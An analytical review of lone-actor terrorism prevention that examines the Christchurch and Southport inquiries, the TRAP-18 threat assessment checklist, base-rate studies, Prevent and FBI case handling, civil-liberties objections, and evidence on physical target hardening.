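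A stricter licensing check might also have failed, since the attacker could have found better referees or hidden his views from them. But licensing officers could have stopped him from buying guns legally just by deciding that nobody who knew him well had vouched for him, without having to discover a plot. Of the defenses available in New Zealand at the time, licensing had the best chance of stopping or delaying this attack.

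The commission also found that the intelligence agencies had concentrated inappropriately on Islamist terrorism without properly assessing other threats. The security service began seriously studying right-wing extremism only in 2018. Many Muslims told the commission that the state had treated them as suspects while neglecting threats against them. But the commission concluded that this imbalance was not why the agencies missed the attacker. That may be right, because he avoided joining any group in New Zealand that informants could have entered. Still, it is hard to know what the agencies would have found in a movement they had barely examined.

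### Southport, 2024

A 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in northwest England, on July 29, 2024. He killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, and wounded eight other children and two adults. Unlike the Christchurch attacker, he was well known to the authorities. His school had referred him three times to Prevent, Britain's program for stopping people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism.

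The attack did not count as terrorism under British law, which requires that the attacker act to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Prosecutors found no evidence of one. He was convicted under terrorism law because he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual, and possessing it is a crime whatever the motive. Lord Anderson's *Lessons for Prevent* (2025), a review for the government, notes that the judge did not sentence him as a terrorist. Without evidence of such a cause, he also does not meet the usual definition of a lone actor.

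The case is still relevant because he planned the attack alone, and detecting him posed the same problem. People around him saw worrying behavior and reported it to a counterterrorism program, whose officers had to judge whether he was dangerous before his motive was clear. His lack of a cause mainly affected which agency considered him its responsibility.

The Southport attacker was first referred to Prevent in December 2019, when he was 13, and twice more in 2021. Counter-terrorism police closed all three referrals without sending them to Channel, the local multi-agency panel that supports people at risk of radicalization. A Prevent learning review, which the government published in February 2025, found that officers had focused too much on the absence of a distinct ideology and too little on his grievances and complex needs. Garden Court North Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report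 finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* likewise notes that officials dismissed concerns partly because he expressed no clear ideology.

A clear ideology would not necessarily have led to a better result. Anderson also reviewed the case of Ali Harbi Ali, an Islamic State supporter who murdered the member of Parliament David Amess in 2021. Years earlier, Prevent had correctly categorized Ali and accepted him for support, but it misjudged the danger he posed and closed his case too soon.

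The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, describes how much the authorities knew about the Southport attacker. In October 2019 he repeatedly took a knife to school. That December, after leaving the school, he returned with weapons, intending to kill a particular pupil. When he could not reach that pupil, he attacked another with a hockey stick. Staff at his next school learned that he had searched for school shootings and asked about pictures of severed heads. Social workers and youth justice staff knew that he had assaulted his father. His records reached his last school in 2022, but nobody there opened them until after the attack.

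Fulford's most important conclusion was that no organization took responsibility for the danger the boy posed to others. Child protection services dealt mainly with harm to the child, the council's family support service with parenting, and Prevent with terrorism. Each could reasonably regard part of the problem as somebody else's job, which led to an "inappropriate merry-go-round" of referrals and closed cases. Several agencies also used his autism to excuse his violence. Fulford warned against associating autism with violence in general, but found that it increased the risk in this boy's case.

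The clearest missed opportunity came on March 17, 2022, when the boy went missing and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two probationary constables who handled the incident knew little of his history and did not arrest him. Fulford found that officers who understood that history would have arrested him and would probably have searched his home, where they would have learned of the terrorist manual and of materials he had bought to make the poison ricin.

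This counterfactual is unusually strong because the evidence already existed. It is less certain that finding it would have prevented the attack. He was 15 at the time, and the attack was more than two years away, so prevention would have depended on what courts, social workers and doctors did with him in the meantime. Fulford thought it "highly likely" that the attack would not have happened if suitable arrangements and reasonable resources had been in place from December 2019.

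In the week before the attack, the attacker's parents learned that their son was secretly collecting deadly weapons and still intended to carry out some kind of attack. They told no one because they did not want him taken into care or custody. Fulford was more certain on this point, concluding that the police would undoubtedly have arrested the son if his parents had reported what they knew. A tip would have had a better chance of preventing the attack here than in any of the other three cases, because so little time was left and the weapons were in the house.

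### Britain's response to the Southport Inquiry

Counter Terrorism Policing, the national police network that assesses Prevent referrals, acknowledged that it had contributed to "the collective failure to manage the perpetrator’s risk". In July 2026 the government agreed with all 67 of Fulford's recommendations, although 27 were for other organizations to carry out and ten were for the inquiry's second phase to consider. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) reports that police now need a senior officer's approval to close the case of someone referred to Prevent more than once. It also describes new guidance that a referral does not require a clear ideology, and a taskforce that is studying extreme violence that lacks one.

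The government also intends to make it a crime to plan a mass-casualty attack, whatever the motive. Under terrorism law, police can already arrest people for preparing an attack, but only if prosecutors can show a terrorist purpose. The new offense would extend that power to people like the Southport attacker. It would not help police find them, and officers would still need evidence that a person was planning an attack, not just fantasizing about one.

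The main problem Fulford identified remains unsolved. He recommended that a single agency or structure coordinate the handling of children and young people who pose a high risk of serious harm, but left its form to the inquiry's second phase. That phase began with two weeks of seminar-style hearings in September 2026 (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). In October the inquiry heard that local councils need guidance on violent people so that they do not have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). The second report is due in spring 2027.

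The inquiry will also consider online purchases. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry*, a blog post from a British policing think tank, notes the inquiry's finding that too few online tripwires existed to reveal a worrying course of conduct. A retailer who sells one knife sees an ordinary sale, and only someone who could see purchases from several retailers would notice an arsenal. Norway's customs list was an attempt at this kind of monitoring. It produced Breivik's name but failed because nobody assessed the name in time, so more tripwires would help only if agencies had enough people to follow up the alerts.

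### The four cases compared

| Attack | Main traces | Who held them | Why no one acted | Defense with the best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood | Messages to an extremist; problems at work | FBI; Army | Late and shallow assessment; two offices each left it to the other | Behavioral threat assessment |
| Norway | Small chemical order | Customs; security service | Nobody examined the tip; officials had not installed planned barriers | Hardening, for the bombing only |
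| Christchurch | Gun accident; foreign donations; racist views | Hospital; activists abroad; family and friends | No duty to report; nobody saw the whole picture | Stricter gun licensing |
| Southport | Knife-carrying; assaults; three referrals; weapons at home | Schools; police; council; health services; parents | No ideology found; no agency in charge; parents' silence | A tip from the parents; earlier threat assessment |

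The choices in the last column are judgments about what could have happened, and the strength of the evidence for them varies. The Norwegian barriers would have kept the van away from the building. Better threat assessment of Hasan would have helped only if he had revealed something and the Army or the FBI had acted on it.

Two of the attackers had contacted prominent extremists, but only the FBI noticed, and it misread the messages. The authorities learned of the attacker in Norway from a purchase and of the one in Southport from a school. More surveillance of known extremists would have helped little in either case. More staff to follow up tips might have helped more, although the Southport agencies had already dealt with the boy for years without agreeing on who was in charge.

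### Hindsight

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those he had told of a British victory put it at 57%, even though he had asked them to judge from the events before the outcome.

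An inquiry into an attack is especially prone to hindsight bias. Its members already know who the attacker was and can look for documents about him, while the officers at the time had thousands of documents about many people. Hasan's question about martyrdom is alarming to anyone who knows what he did, but in San Diego it was one item in an investigation that generated 70 to 75 documents per working day.

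The Webster Commission tried to avoid hindsight bias by judging the FBI's decisions on the information available at the time. This mattered for an email Hasan sent his brother six days before the shooting, saying he had repaid a debt and explaining what to do with his property if he died. The commission pointed out that a soldier about to leave for Afghanistan might well write the same thing, even though the email reads like a farewell.

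Even a fair inquiry, like the databases of attackers, leaves out people who showed the same signs but never attacked. The FBI's San Diego office had sent other offices similar leads about other people who contacted al-Awlaki. To know how much weight Hasan's messages deserved, the FBI would have to know what became of those people. If nearly all of them proved harmless, a brief check may have been a sensible response to such leads, even though it was disastrous in Hasan's case.

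Prevent faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. It received 6,287 referrals in the year to March 2020, including the Southport attacker's first, according to Home Office statistics. Suppose that 2,000 teenagers in a country have taken a knife to school and talked about killing, and that one of them later carries out a massacre. An inquiry would find both signs in his file and could truthfully report that the authorities had missed them, but no inquiry would examine the other 1,999 files, which would contain the same signs. If proper supervision took 200 hours of staff time per teenager, supervising all of them would take 400,000 hours, or the work of about 240 people for a year.

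Supervision might still be worthwhile, because a teenager who carries a knife and talks about killing is much more likely to injure one person than to attack a dance class, and supervision could prevent some of those injuries too. By December 2019 the Southport attacker had already planned to kill one pupil and assaulted another, which was reason enough to manage him closely even if nobody could foresee a massacre. Breivik's chemical order gave much weaker grounds for acting, because it would have meant little on its own.

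Inquiries also mainly examine the harm that results from doing too little. If Hasan had been harmless, the Washington investigator's reluctance to damage his career would have seemed considerate, and an interview that ended his promotion prospects might have led to a complaint of religious discrimination. An inquiry into a shooting has no reason to look for people whom the authorities investigated and wrongly harmed. Inquiries therefore tend to recommend more reporting and lower thresholds without estimating how many harmless people these changes would affect.

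It was bad practice to leave a lead about a possible threat unread for 90 days, and to leave a pupil's safety records unopened for more than two years, whether or not the person turned out to be dangerous. The FBI had already recognized part of its problem before the shooting. In September 2009 it told its offices to check the relevant databases, including the one with Hasan's messages, when they assessed possible terrorists, but the instruction didn't take effect until November 15, ten days after the shooting.

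To find out which signs deserve more attention, an inquiry could compare the attacker's file with a random sample of similar files from the same office and period. Reviewers who did not know which person had attacked could rate each file. If they picked out the attacker, the officers had missed something that others could see. Otherwise, the signs in his file were too common to identify him, and it would be unfair to blame the officers for not foreseeing the attack.

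## How well behavioral threat assessment separates attackers from others

Behavioral threat assessment starts with a person who has already worried somebody, so assessors do not have to search a whole population for an attacker. The inquiries into Fort Hood and Southport found failures in both judging how dangerous that person was and managing the case.

### From a report to a plan

Programs differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps. Suppose a teacher hears a 16-year-old praise a massacre and say he would like to carry one out.

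1. The teacher tells the person responsible for pupils' safety, who reports the remark to the police or a threat assessment team.
2. An officer triages the report by checking whether anyone is in immediate danger and whether the boy is already on file. Many cases end here.
3. The agencies that know the boy pool their information. The school may have his essays, a doctor his medical history, and the police a record of violence at home.
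4. Assessors judge how far he has moved toward an attack, often with the help of a checklist.
5. The team manages the case. It may arrange treatment or mentoring, supervise him, get weapons out of his home, or have him arrested if he has committed a crime. It reviews the plan as his circumstances change.

The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes the British version. Specialist police officers assess each referral to Prevent and decide whether to send it to a Channel panel, which the local council chairs. The panel can offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and careers. Channel is voluntary, and a parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18. If the person refuses or becomes more dangerous, the police take over the case.

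The checklist in the fourth step supports structured professional judgment, in which the assessor works through a fixed list of signs drawn from research, records which are present, and then decides what they mean in the particular case. An actuarial tool instead adds up points and converts the total into a level of risk. Amman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments in which structured tools outperformed unaided opinion. The meta-analysis covered risk assessment in general, so it is only indirect evidence about terrorism.

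Threat assessors ask what a particular person has been doing lately, whatever their background, while profilers start with a list of traits and look for people who have them. A profile of lone actors would be of little use even if it were lawful. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes a German psychiatrist's evaluations of 29 Islamist terrorists, which revealed no distinctive type.

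### The TRAP-18

The best-studied checklist for lone actors is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, which the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed. Eight of its 18 items are "proximal warning behaviors", changes in conduct that may mean an attack is approaching:

- pathway: researching, planning or preparing an attack
- fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually at the expense of work and relationships
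- identification: seeing oneself as a soldier for a cause, or as the successor of earlier attackers
- novel aggression: a first act of violence, often to test one's own resolve
- energy burst: more activity related to the target, usually in the last days or weeks
- leakage: telling a third party of an intent to do harm
- last resort: signs that the person feels he must act, and soon
- directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or the police

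The other ten items are "distal characteristics", which usually appear earlier and last longer. They are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure to join a group, dependence on an online community, a thwarted career, increasingly rigid and contemptuous thinking, the lack of a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, inventive planning, and a history of criminal violence.

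The TRAP-18 has no cutoff score. Guldimann and Meloy compare its use to a weather forecast. Distal characteristics alone justify a "watch", in which assessors monitor the person and review the case regularly. A single proximal behavior justifies a "warning", which calls for active steps such as interviewing the person and his family, checking records and drawing up a safety plan. They add that three of the distal characteristics (grievance, ideology and changed thinking) may together justify active steps too. Such a low threshold for active steps makes sense only if the first steps do little harm to someone who turns out to pose no threat.

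Meloy and his colleagues first tested the checklist on 22 people who had carried out terrorist attacks in Europe between 1980 and 2015, 15 of them alone. Independent raters agreed closely on which items were present, with a mean kappa of 0.895, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the lone attackers showed 13 of the 18 items. But the study had no comparison group, so it could show only that the checklist describes attackers well.

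In the largest study that Guldimann and Meloy review, Meloy and Paul Gill applied the checklist to 111 lone actors from the United States and Europe. Of these, 70% showed at least half of the items, and pathway, fixation, identification and leakage were each present in at least 77%. The authorities had stopped 44 of the 111. Investigators had evidence of planning or preparation for 93% of those 44, compared with 72% of the 67 who succeeded. This difference may arise because the study counted a plot as thwarted only if it led to a conviction, and prosecutors can seldom convict someone of planning an attack without evidence of planning. It could also mean that visible preparation gets people caught.

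Two studies compared attackers with people who did not attack:

| Study | Groups | Proximal behaviors that distinguished the violent group |
|---|---|---|
| Challacombe and Lucas | 30 violent and 28 nonviolent American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority | Pathway, identification, leakage, last resort |
| Meloy and colleagues | 33 North American attackers and 23 people whom the authorities had managed successfully | Pathway, identification, energy burst, last resort, and no direct threat |

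Challacombe and Lucas, who had no part in developing the TRAP-18, classified 58 cases by the number of TRAP-18 items present in each and got 44 (75.9%) right. Calling everyone violent would have got 30 right. The tool therefore adds information, but about half of these people were violent. In a caseload where almost nobody is, the same accuracy would produce mostly false positives, as in the earlier screening example.

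Leakage did not distinguish the attackers from the non-attackers in Meloy's own comparison, probably because many people come to the authorities' attention by saying something alarming. The attackers were also less likely to have threatened their target directly. Assessors should still take threats seriously, but they should not be reassured by the absence of one.

Both comparisons are skewed because investigators learn far more about someone who has attacked than about someone who hasn't, so the attacker's file will contain more signs even if the two people behaved identically. In the second comparison, some of the 23 managed people might also have attacked if nobody had stepped in, so they may have been as dangerous as the 33 attackers.

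Amman and colleagues report that a review of six tools found the strongest results for the TRAP-18, with a pooled correlation of 0.62 between its ratings and what people had done. In the studies behind that figure, raters assessed people whose outcomes had already occurred. The researchers acknowledge that the field still needs prospective studies, in which assessors rate people first and wait to see what happens. Meloy, one of the researchers, earns income from the TRAP-18 manual and from training. Guldimann and Meloy warn that developers tend to get better results with their own instruments than outsiders do.

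### What anyone could have seen before the Pittsburgh attack

Amman and colleagues applied the TRAP-18 to Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in October 2018. They found six of the eight proximal behaviors and seven of the ten distal characteristics, or 72% of the list. He looks like an obvious danger by that count, but he had not come to any agency's attention before the attack.

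Much of the evidence did not exist, or nobody else could see it, until it was too late to prevent the attack. Bowers planned in private, and his last-minute post, the only leakage, is also the main evidence for "last resort". The researchers coded "identification" largely from what he said in custody about being a soldier in a war, and "mental disorder" from a psychiatrist's interviews with him in prison, although the experts in the case disagreed about his diagnosis. They also used the outcome, the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, as part of their evidence for inventive planning.

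Other signs were public. Bowers posted 627 times on the social network Gab between January and October 2018, mostly antisemitic material, and he posted more often as the attack approached. In September he shared a picture of his guns. About two weeks before the attack he mocked HIAS, a Jewish refugee charity, and linked to its list of events. One of the congregations that met at the synagogue supported HIAS.

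A reader of these posts could have recognized fixation, a justifying ideology and moral outrage. Under the TRAP-18's rule, fixation alone would call for an interview. But someone would first have had to report Bowers, and his views did not stand out much on Gab. Amman and colleagues describe his earlier posts as antisemitic but not threatening, and he had no history of criminal violence. An interview might have unsettled him, or the agent might have met a quiet man with offensive opinions and closed the case. The agent could have used the tool to decide what to ask about, but not to distinguish Bowers from the many others who posted similar things and never attacked.

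### The same signs in the general population

To find out how unusual such signs are, researchers need to look for them in people who are not terrorists. In *The Base Rate Study* (2020), Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues surveyed 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 through an online panel, about half of them in Britain and the rest in the United States and Western Europe. They compared the answers with their records of 125 lone actors who had planned attacks between 1990 and 2015.

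People may lie about things like contact with extremists, so the researchers asked in two ways. They asked 706 respondents the sensitive questions directly. The others saw lists of statements and reported how many were true of them, without saying which. Each list contained five harmless statements for 703 people, and the same five plus a sensitive one for 699. If the second group's average is 0.1 higher, about 10% of its members must have counted the sensitive statement.

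The indirect method failed. People with the longer lists often reported fewer true statements, and the estimate for online contact with extremists was minus 40%. The researchers therefore relied on the direct answers for sensitive items, and on all 2,108 respondents for the rest.

| More common among lone actors | More common in the survey | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal convictions and prison | Bullying in childhood | Reading lone attackers' propaganda |
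| Drug or alcohol abuse | Chronic stress | Reading about lone attackers |
| Military experience | Money or relationship problems | |
| Diagnosed mental disorder | Being ignored or disrespected | |
| Unemployment | A death in the family | |
| Thrill-seeking and low self-control | Being a victim of assault | |
| A recent crisis; escalating anger | Having children; attending university | |

The lone actors and the survey respondents had almost the same average number of nonsensitive background traits, such as unemployment or military service, at about 5.6 per person. The survey respondents reported more recent troubles, with an average of 5.3 compared with 3.2 for the lone actors. The lone actors had far more signs of contact with extremism, with an average of 2.7 compared with 0.7 for the survey respondents.

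Some of the alarming signs are common. Nearly 20% of the people the researchers asked directly had looked at an extremist group's propaganda, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, and 10.9% had dealt with extremists online. In the full sample, 22.6% knew of someone with an extremist ideology and 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. If the same share of adults had witnessed such a threat in a country with 50 million adults, 3.9 million people would have something they could report.

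Clemmow and colleagues warn that the two groups' data are not fully comparable. The respondents described their own lives, while the information on lone actors came mainly from court records and the press. Reporters seldom mention ordinary troubles, such as a friend breaking a promise, so these are probably undercounted among lone actors. The panel was also not a representative sample. The result that lone actors had fewer troubles than the public is therefore weak. The finding that troubles are very common among people who never attack anyone is much more reliable, and it matters more to an assessor.

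A bereavement or a lost job is a poor reason to single someone out as a threat. Assessors should not ignore such events, though, because they may explain why a particular person is getting worse and suggest how to help him.

### Comparing attackers with other attackers and with extremists

A sign that distinguishes lone actors from the public may not distinguish them from other violent people. In *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020) compared 68 American lone-actor terrorists with 115 solo mass murderers, each of whom had killed at least four people. They used a computer to sort all 183 cases into clusters with similar features, then checked how the two kinds of offender were distributed across the clusters.

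Every cluster included both terrorists and mass murderers. The two groups differed most clearly in their ties to other people. Only 16.2% of the terrorists were in the cluster without any links to extremists or criminal associates, compared with 60% of the mass murderers. The terrorists also leaked more, with 82.4% in the high-leakage cluster compared with 58.3% of the mass murderers. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose cases. The sample included terrorists who had only planned an attack, some of whom the police may have caught because they talked, but it left out would-be mass murderers who talked and were stopped.

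"High leakage" is a broad label that includes letting others know about a grievance. Only about 22% of the 183 offenders gave a warning about the specific event, so a team that waits for such a warning will miss most offenders.

The overlap supports assessing people by their conduct, whatever their motive. A service that handles only ideological cases will drop people or refer them elsewhere even when they resemble terrorists in most other ways, as happened with the Southport attacker's referrals.

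Comparing this study with the survey gives a rough idea of how informative individual signs are. About 56% of the study's 183 offenders had expressed a desire to hurt others, roughly four times the share of survey respondents. About 38% had stockpiled weapons, roughly 11 times the share of respondents who said they had access to a stockpile. The second ratio is too high, because all the offenders were American and half of the respondents lived in Britain, where guns are much rarer. Even so, preparation seems to distinguish offenders from other people better than anger does.

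*Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with a comparison group closer to the one assessors face. The study compared posts by 26 right-wing extremists later convicted of offenses motivated by their beliefs with posts by 48 people on the same platforms who held similar views but had no such convictions. The convicted users talked more about violent action, planning and logistics. Ideological debate was equally common in both groups. In the hand-coded posts, hateful content was somewhat more common among the convicted users, but the researchers consider it an unreliable sign because so many extremists post it.

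They then trained a model on 119,473 posts to predict which group an author belonged to. Its best version had an AUC of 0.71, which means it would rate a batch of posts from a convicted user as more suspicious than a batch from another user 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its overall accuracy was 77%, but predicting "not convicted" every time would have been 73% accurate.

Even that modest result depended heavily on the length and punctuation of the posts. When the model could use only their topics, its AUC fell to 0.58. Length and punctuation may partly reflect the platform. Convicted users wrote 91% of the posts collected from the forum Iron March, but only 10% of those from the chat service Discord, where messages are likely to be shorter. The model may therefore have learned to recognize posts from the forum as well as posts by future offenders. The results suggest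 what a human assessor should look for in a suspect's posts, but they give little reason to use software to pick out suspects.

### How programs handle cases

In the United States, the FBI handles many of the tips about possible terrorists. It can open an "assessment" without factual evidence of a threat, and moves to an investigation if it finds some. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Identify Homegrown Violent Extremists* (2020) evaluated how well this process worked from 2012 to 2018. The FBI's own review of assessments closed from 2014 to 2016 had judged 6% of them inadequate. Its field offices then failed to act properly on nearly 40% of the inadequate ones, or about 2.4% of all those reviewed, for 18 months. After the auditors asked about the delay, the FBI reexamined these cases and opened new investigations from some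 of them.

Good Morning America's *DOJ watchdog faults FBI investigations into 'homegrown violent extremists'* quotes a Justice Department audit, which found that people the FBI had previously looked at carried out at least six attacks in the United States. The audit's public version blacks out the number of threats and suspicious incidents reported to the FBI, so readers cannot tell how rare such cases were. The audit also covered only people inspired by global jihad. Just Security's *About Those FBI Counterterrorism Assessments* objected that this definition left out white supremacists, who had killed more people in the United States since September 11.

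Some field offices had started rechecking closed cases, because a person can turn violent after an assessment ends, and they sometimes found new evidence. The FBI's lawyers had advised that rechecking a case where the original work was adequate could infringe civil liberties. The inspector general did not settle the question but told the bureau to decide on a consistent rule. The auditors also found that the FBI had no comprehensive strategy for handling the growing number of tips or for telling a terrorist threat from a mental health crisis.

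Police officers and health service staff have worked together at Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre since 2006, dealing with people who are obsessed with politicians or the royal family. In an early study of 100 of its cases, David James and colleagues found that 86 people had a psychotic illness, and 57 went into hospital after the center stepped in. Queensland opened a similar center in 2013. New South Wales and Victoria set up their own units after a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café in 2014.

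These centers clearly get ill people into treatment, which is worth doing in any case, but how much violence they prevent is harder to determine. James and a colleague later compared people's behavior before and after the British center intervened and found fewer worrying communications and fewer contacts with the police afterward. But people come to the center's attention when their behavior is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

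Prevent, which is much larger, received 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, 39% more than in the previous year, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. Channel adopted 1,810 of them. More than half of the referrals involved children, and 56% involved no identified ideology. A further 8% concerned a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. Officials attribute part of the rise to publicity after the Southport attack, and the Home Office acknowledges that the rise has put pressure on the system.

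At least 65% of the children whom schools and colleges referred to Prevent were returned to education settings, according to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026). The commissioner wants local safeguarding teams that include counterterrorism police to assess children instead. That could spare many of them a counterterrorism referral, but it would help only if the teams had enough staff and took responsibility for the dangerous children.

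The United States has been cutting its support for threat assessment. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's prevention office lost most of its staff, and the department canceled about $18 million in grants, calling the spending wasteful. Many of those grants had paid for local threat assessment teams and training. Ending the projects early also removed the chance to learn whether they worked.

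### Why nobody knows how many attacks these programs prevent

The Home Office reports that Prevent has supported more than 6,000 people since 2015, but most of them might never have hurt anyone even without that support. No controlled study has established whether Channel, the FBI's assessments or the fixated-threat centers reduce terrorist attacks.

Such a study would be very hard to do. Suppose one in 1,000 people referred to a program would otherwise carry out an attack, which is probably far too high, and that support halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each of two groups, or nine years of referrals to Prevent. They would also have to leave half of them without support, which no government would accept for someone who seemed dangerous.

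Smaller trials could measure other outcomes, such as assaults, carrying weapons or getting treatment, and could compare two kinds of help rather than comparing help with no help. In a precedent from American schools, Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools in Virginia to adopt threat assessment guidelines or wait a year. Among students who had made threats, those at schools using the guidelines were more likely to receive counseling and less likely to face long suspensions. This shows that threat assessment can change how schools respond to students who make threats, though the trial was too small to show an effect on serious violence.

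### Objections and replies

Critics object first to false positives. An assessment can bring police to a teenager's home over a joke, and the record may affect him later. Practitioners reply that they are trying to prevent violence, not to predict it. Guldimann and Meloy compare this work to protecting people who are vulnerable to an infection without knowing which of them would fall ill. This is a good answer when the intervention is counseling that the person needs anyway, but a much weaker one when it is detention or covert surveillance, which can be justified only if the person is dangerous. The Home Office says that a referral creates no criminal record and that Channel requires consent, but a family may not feel free to refuse an offer that comes through the police.

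Stigma is a particular concern for people with autism or a mental illness. According to STV News, 36% of people referred to Prevent in the year to September 2025 had at least one recorded neurodiversity or mental health condition, and 18% were autistic, far above the share in the population. Some of them may be especially open to extremist material, but teachers may also mistake an intense interest for a dangerous one. The Home Office sees these figures as a reason to have health professionals on Channel panels. Ethnicity figures are harder to interpret because officials recorded ethnicity for only about half of referrals.

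Assessment may also chill lawful speech. Most of the distal characteristics in the TRAP-18 are beliefs, feelings or misfortunes, and people who know that an angry post can lead to a visit may keep quiet. In 2021 a New South Wales unit for fixated persons arrested a producer for a YouTube comedian who fiercely criticized the state's deputy premier. Police later dropped the charges. In Britain, *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026) reports that a body linked to the Home Office has collected information on the program's public critics. That is not the same as referring them to Prevent, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who fears that the program polices opinion. Practitioners answer that they look for conduct, such as preparing an attack, and that extreme views alone justify monitoring at most. The research supports that distinction, since views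 separate attackers from other extremists poorly, but busy police officers and teachers may not observe it.

The most serious objection to the method itself is that people may stop reporting. Threat assessment depends on reports from relatives and friends, who have the most to lose if the response is harsh. Mohamed Osman Mohamud went to prison after an FBI sting, although his own father had reported him. The Southport attacker's parents kept quiet because they feared losing their son. Practitioners therefore stress care and confidentiality. Advice lines let relatives discuss a concern before making a formal referral, but no program can guarantee that a report will never lead to an arrest.

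## What evaluations of physical protection show

Physical protection does not depend on a tip or a judgment about anyone's intentions. A barrier across a street stops a driver whether he is a jihadist, a neo-Nazi or, like the Southport attacker, someone without a recognizable cause. In *Fahrzeuganschlag beim Berliner Christopher Street Day, 25. Juli 2026*, an analysis of a vehicle attack near Berlin's Pride celebrations, Ottenheimer (2026) argues that a closed entrance stops any driver, while predicting which individuals will attack does not scale. The British Home Office's impact assessment for a new law on public venues, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Bill* (2024), gives a related reason for physical protection, that officials cannot predict which place an attacker acting on his own initiative will choose.

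A barrier may deter an attacker, stop him, or delay him until the police arrive. A barrier meant only to delay him doesn't have to be very strong. If armed officers can reach a building in seven minutes, a door that takes ten minutes to break down is strong enough.

Delay usually hinders a lone attacker more than a team, because a lone attacker has nobody to share the work with. Organizations can also train people for missions they do not expect to survive. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which covers attacks in more than 150 countries between 1970 and 2016, finds that militants use suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets and succeed with them more often there. Some lone attackers are also willing to die, but few have an organization's equipment.

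### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-studied example of hardening is airline passenger screening, which American airports made universal in January 1973. The economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by type, to test whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, so it can detect whether kidnappings tend to rise as hijackings fall. They added a variable that changes from zero to one when a policy begins to estimate how much the policy raised or lowered the number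 of attacks of each type.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama, where Enders later worked, says that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

An equal number of attacks need not mean equal harm, because a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner. The effect of the detectors is also hard to isolate, because in February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Cuba. A variable that starts in early 1973 captures the effects of both the detectors and the agreement.

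*Testing a rational choice model*, a 2005 study by Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero, separated hijackers by motive. It used survival analysis to estimate how new policies changed the chance of another hijacking attempt as time passed since the last one. New attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. The criminologists found this effect for hijackers without a terrorist purpose, such as people who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, but found no significant effect on terrorist hijackings.

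This result casts doubt on hardening targets against organized terrorists but is more encouraging for hardening them against lone actors. Many of the non-terrorist hijackers were individuals with little equipment, while organizations were behind many of the terrorist hijackings. Lone actors have a political motive like the terrorist hijackers but few resources like the non-terrorist ones, and the study cannot separate the effects of motive and resources.

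### Whether attacks move or become deadlier

Protecting one target sometimes only moves the attack to another. In 2003, better defenses at the American embassy in Turkey led an al-Qaeda cell to attack a less protected British consulate instead, according to an evidence summary by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland.

In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) dispute the common assumption that such displacement is inevitable. Research on ordinary crime often finds the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls at places or among groups that the measure did not target. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews of crime prevention at particular places. Most of the measures had modest to moderate effects, and they did not push much crime into nearby areas. However, evidence from terrorism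 deserves more weight, because burglars are a poor guide to the behavior of someone determined to kill.

In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) tested whether the security measures introduced after September 11 displaced attacks to easier targets. If they had, attacks on American targets should have fallen in the United States and risen abroad. The researchers found no support for this pattern and concluded that the measures had a large influence on targets in both places. But the United States was also arresting and killing al-Qaeda members at the time, so other policies may account for much of the change.

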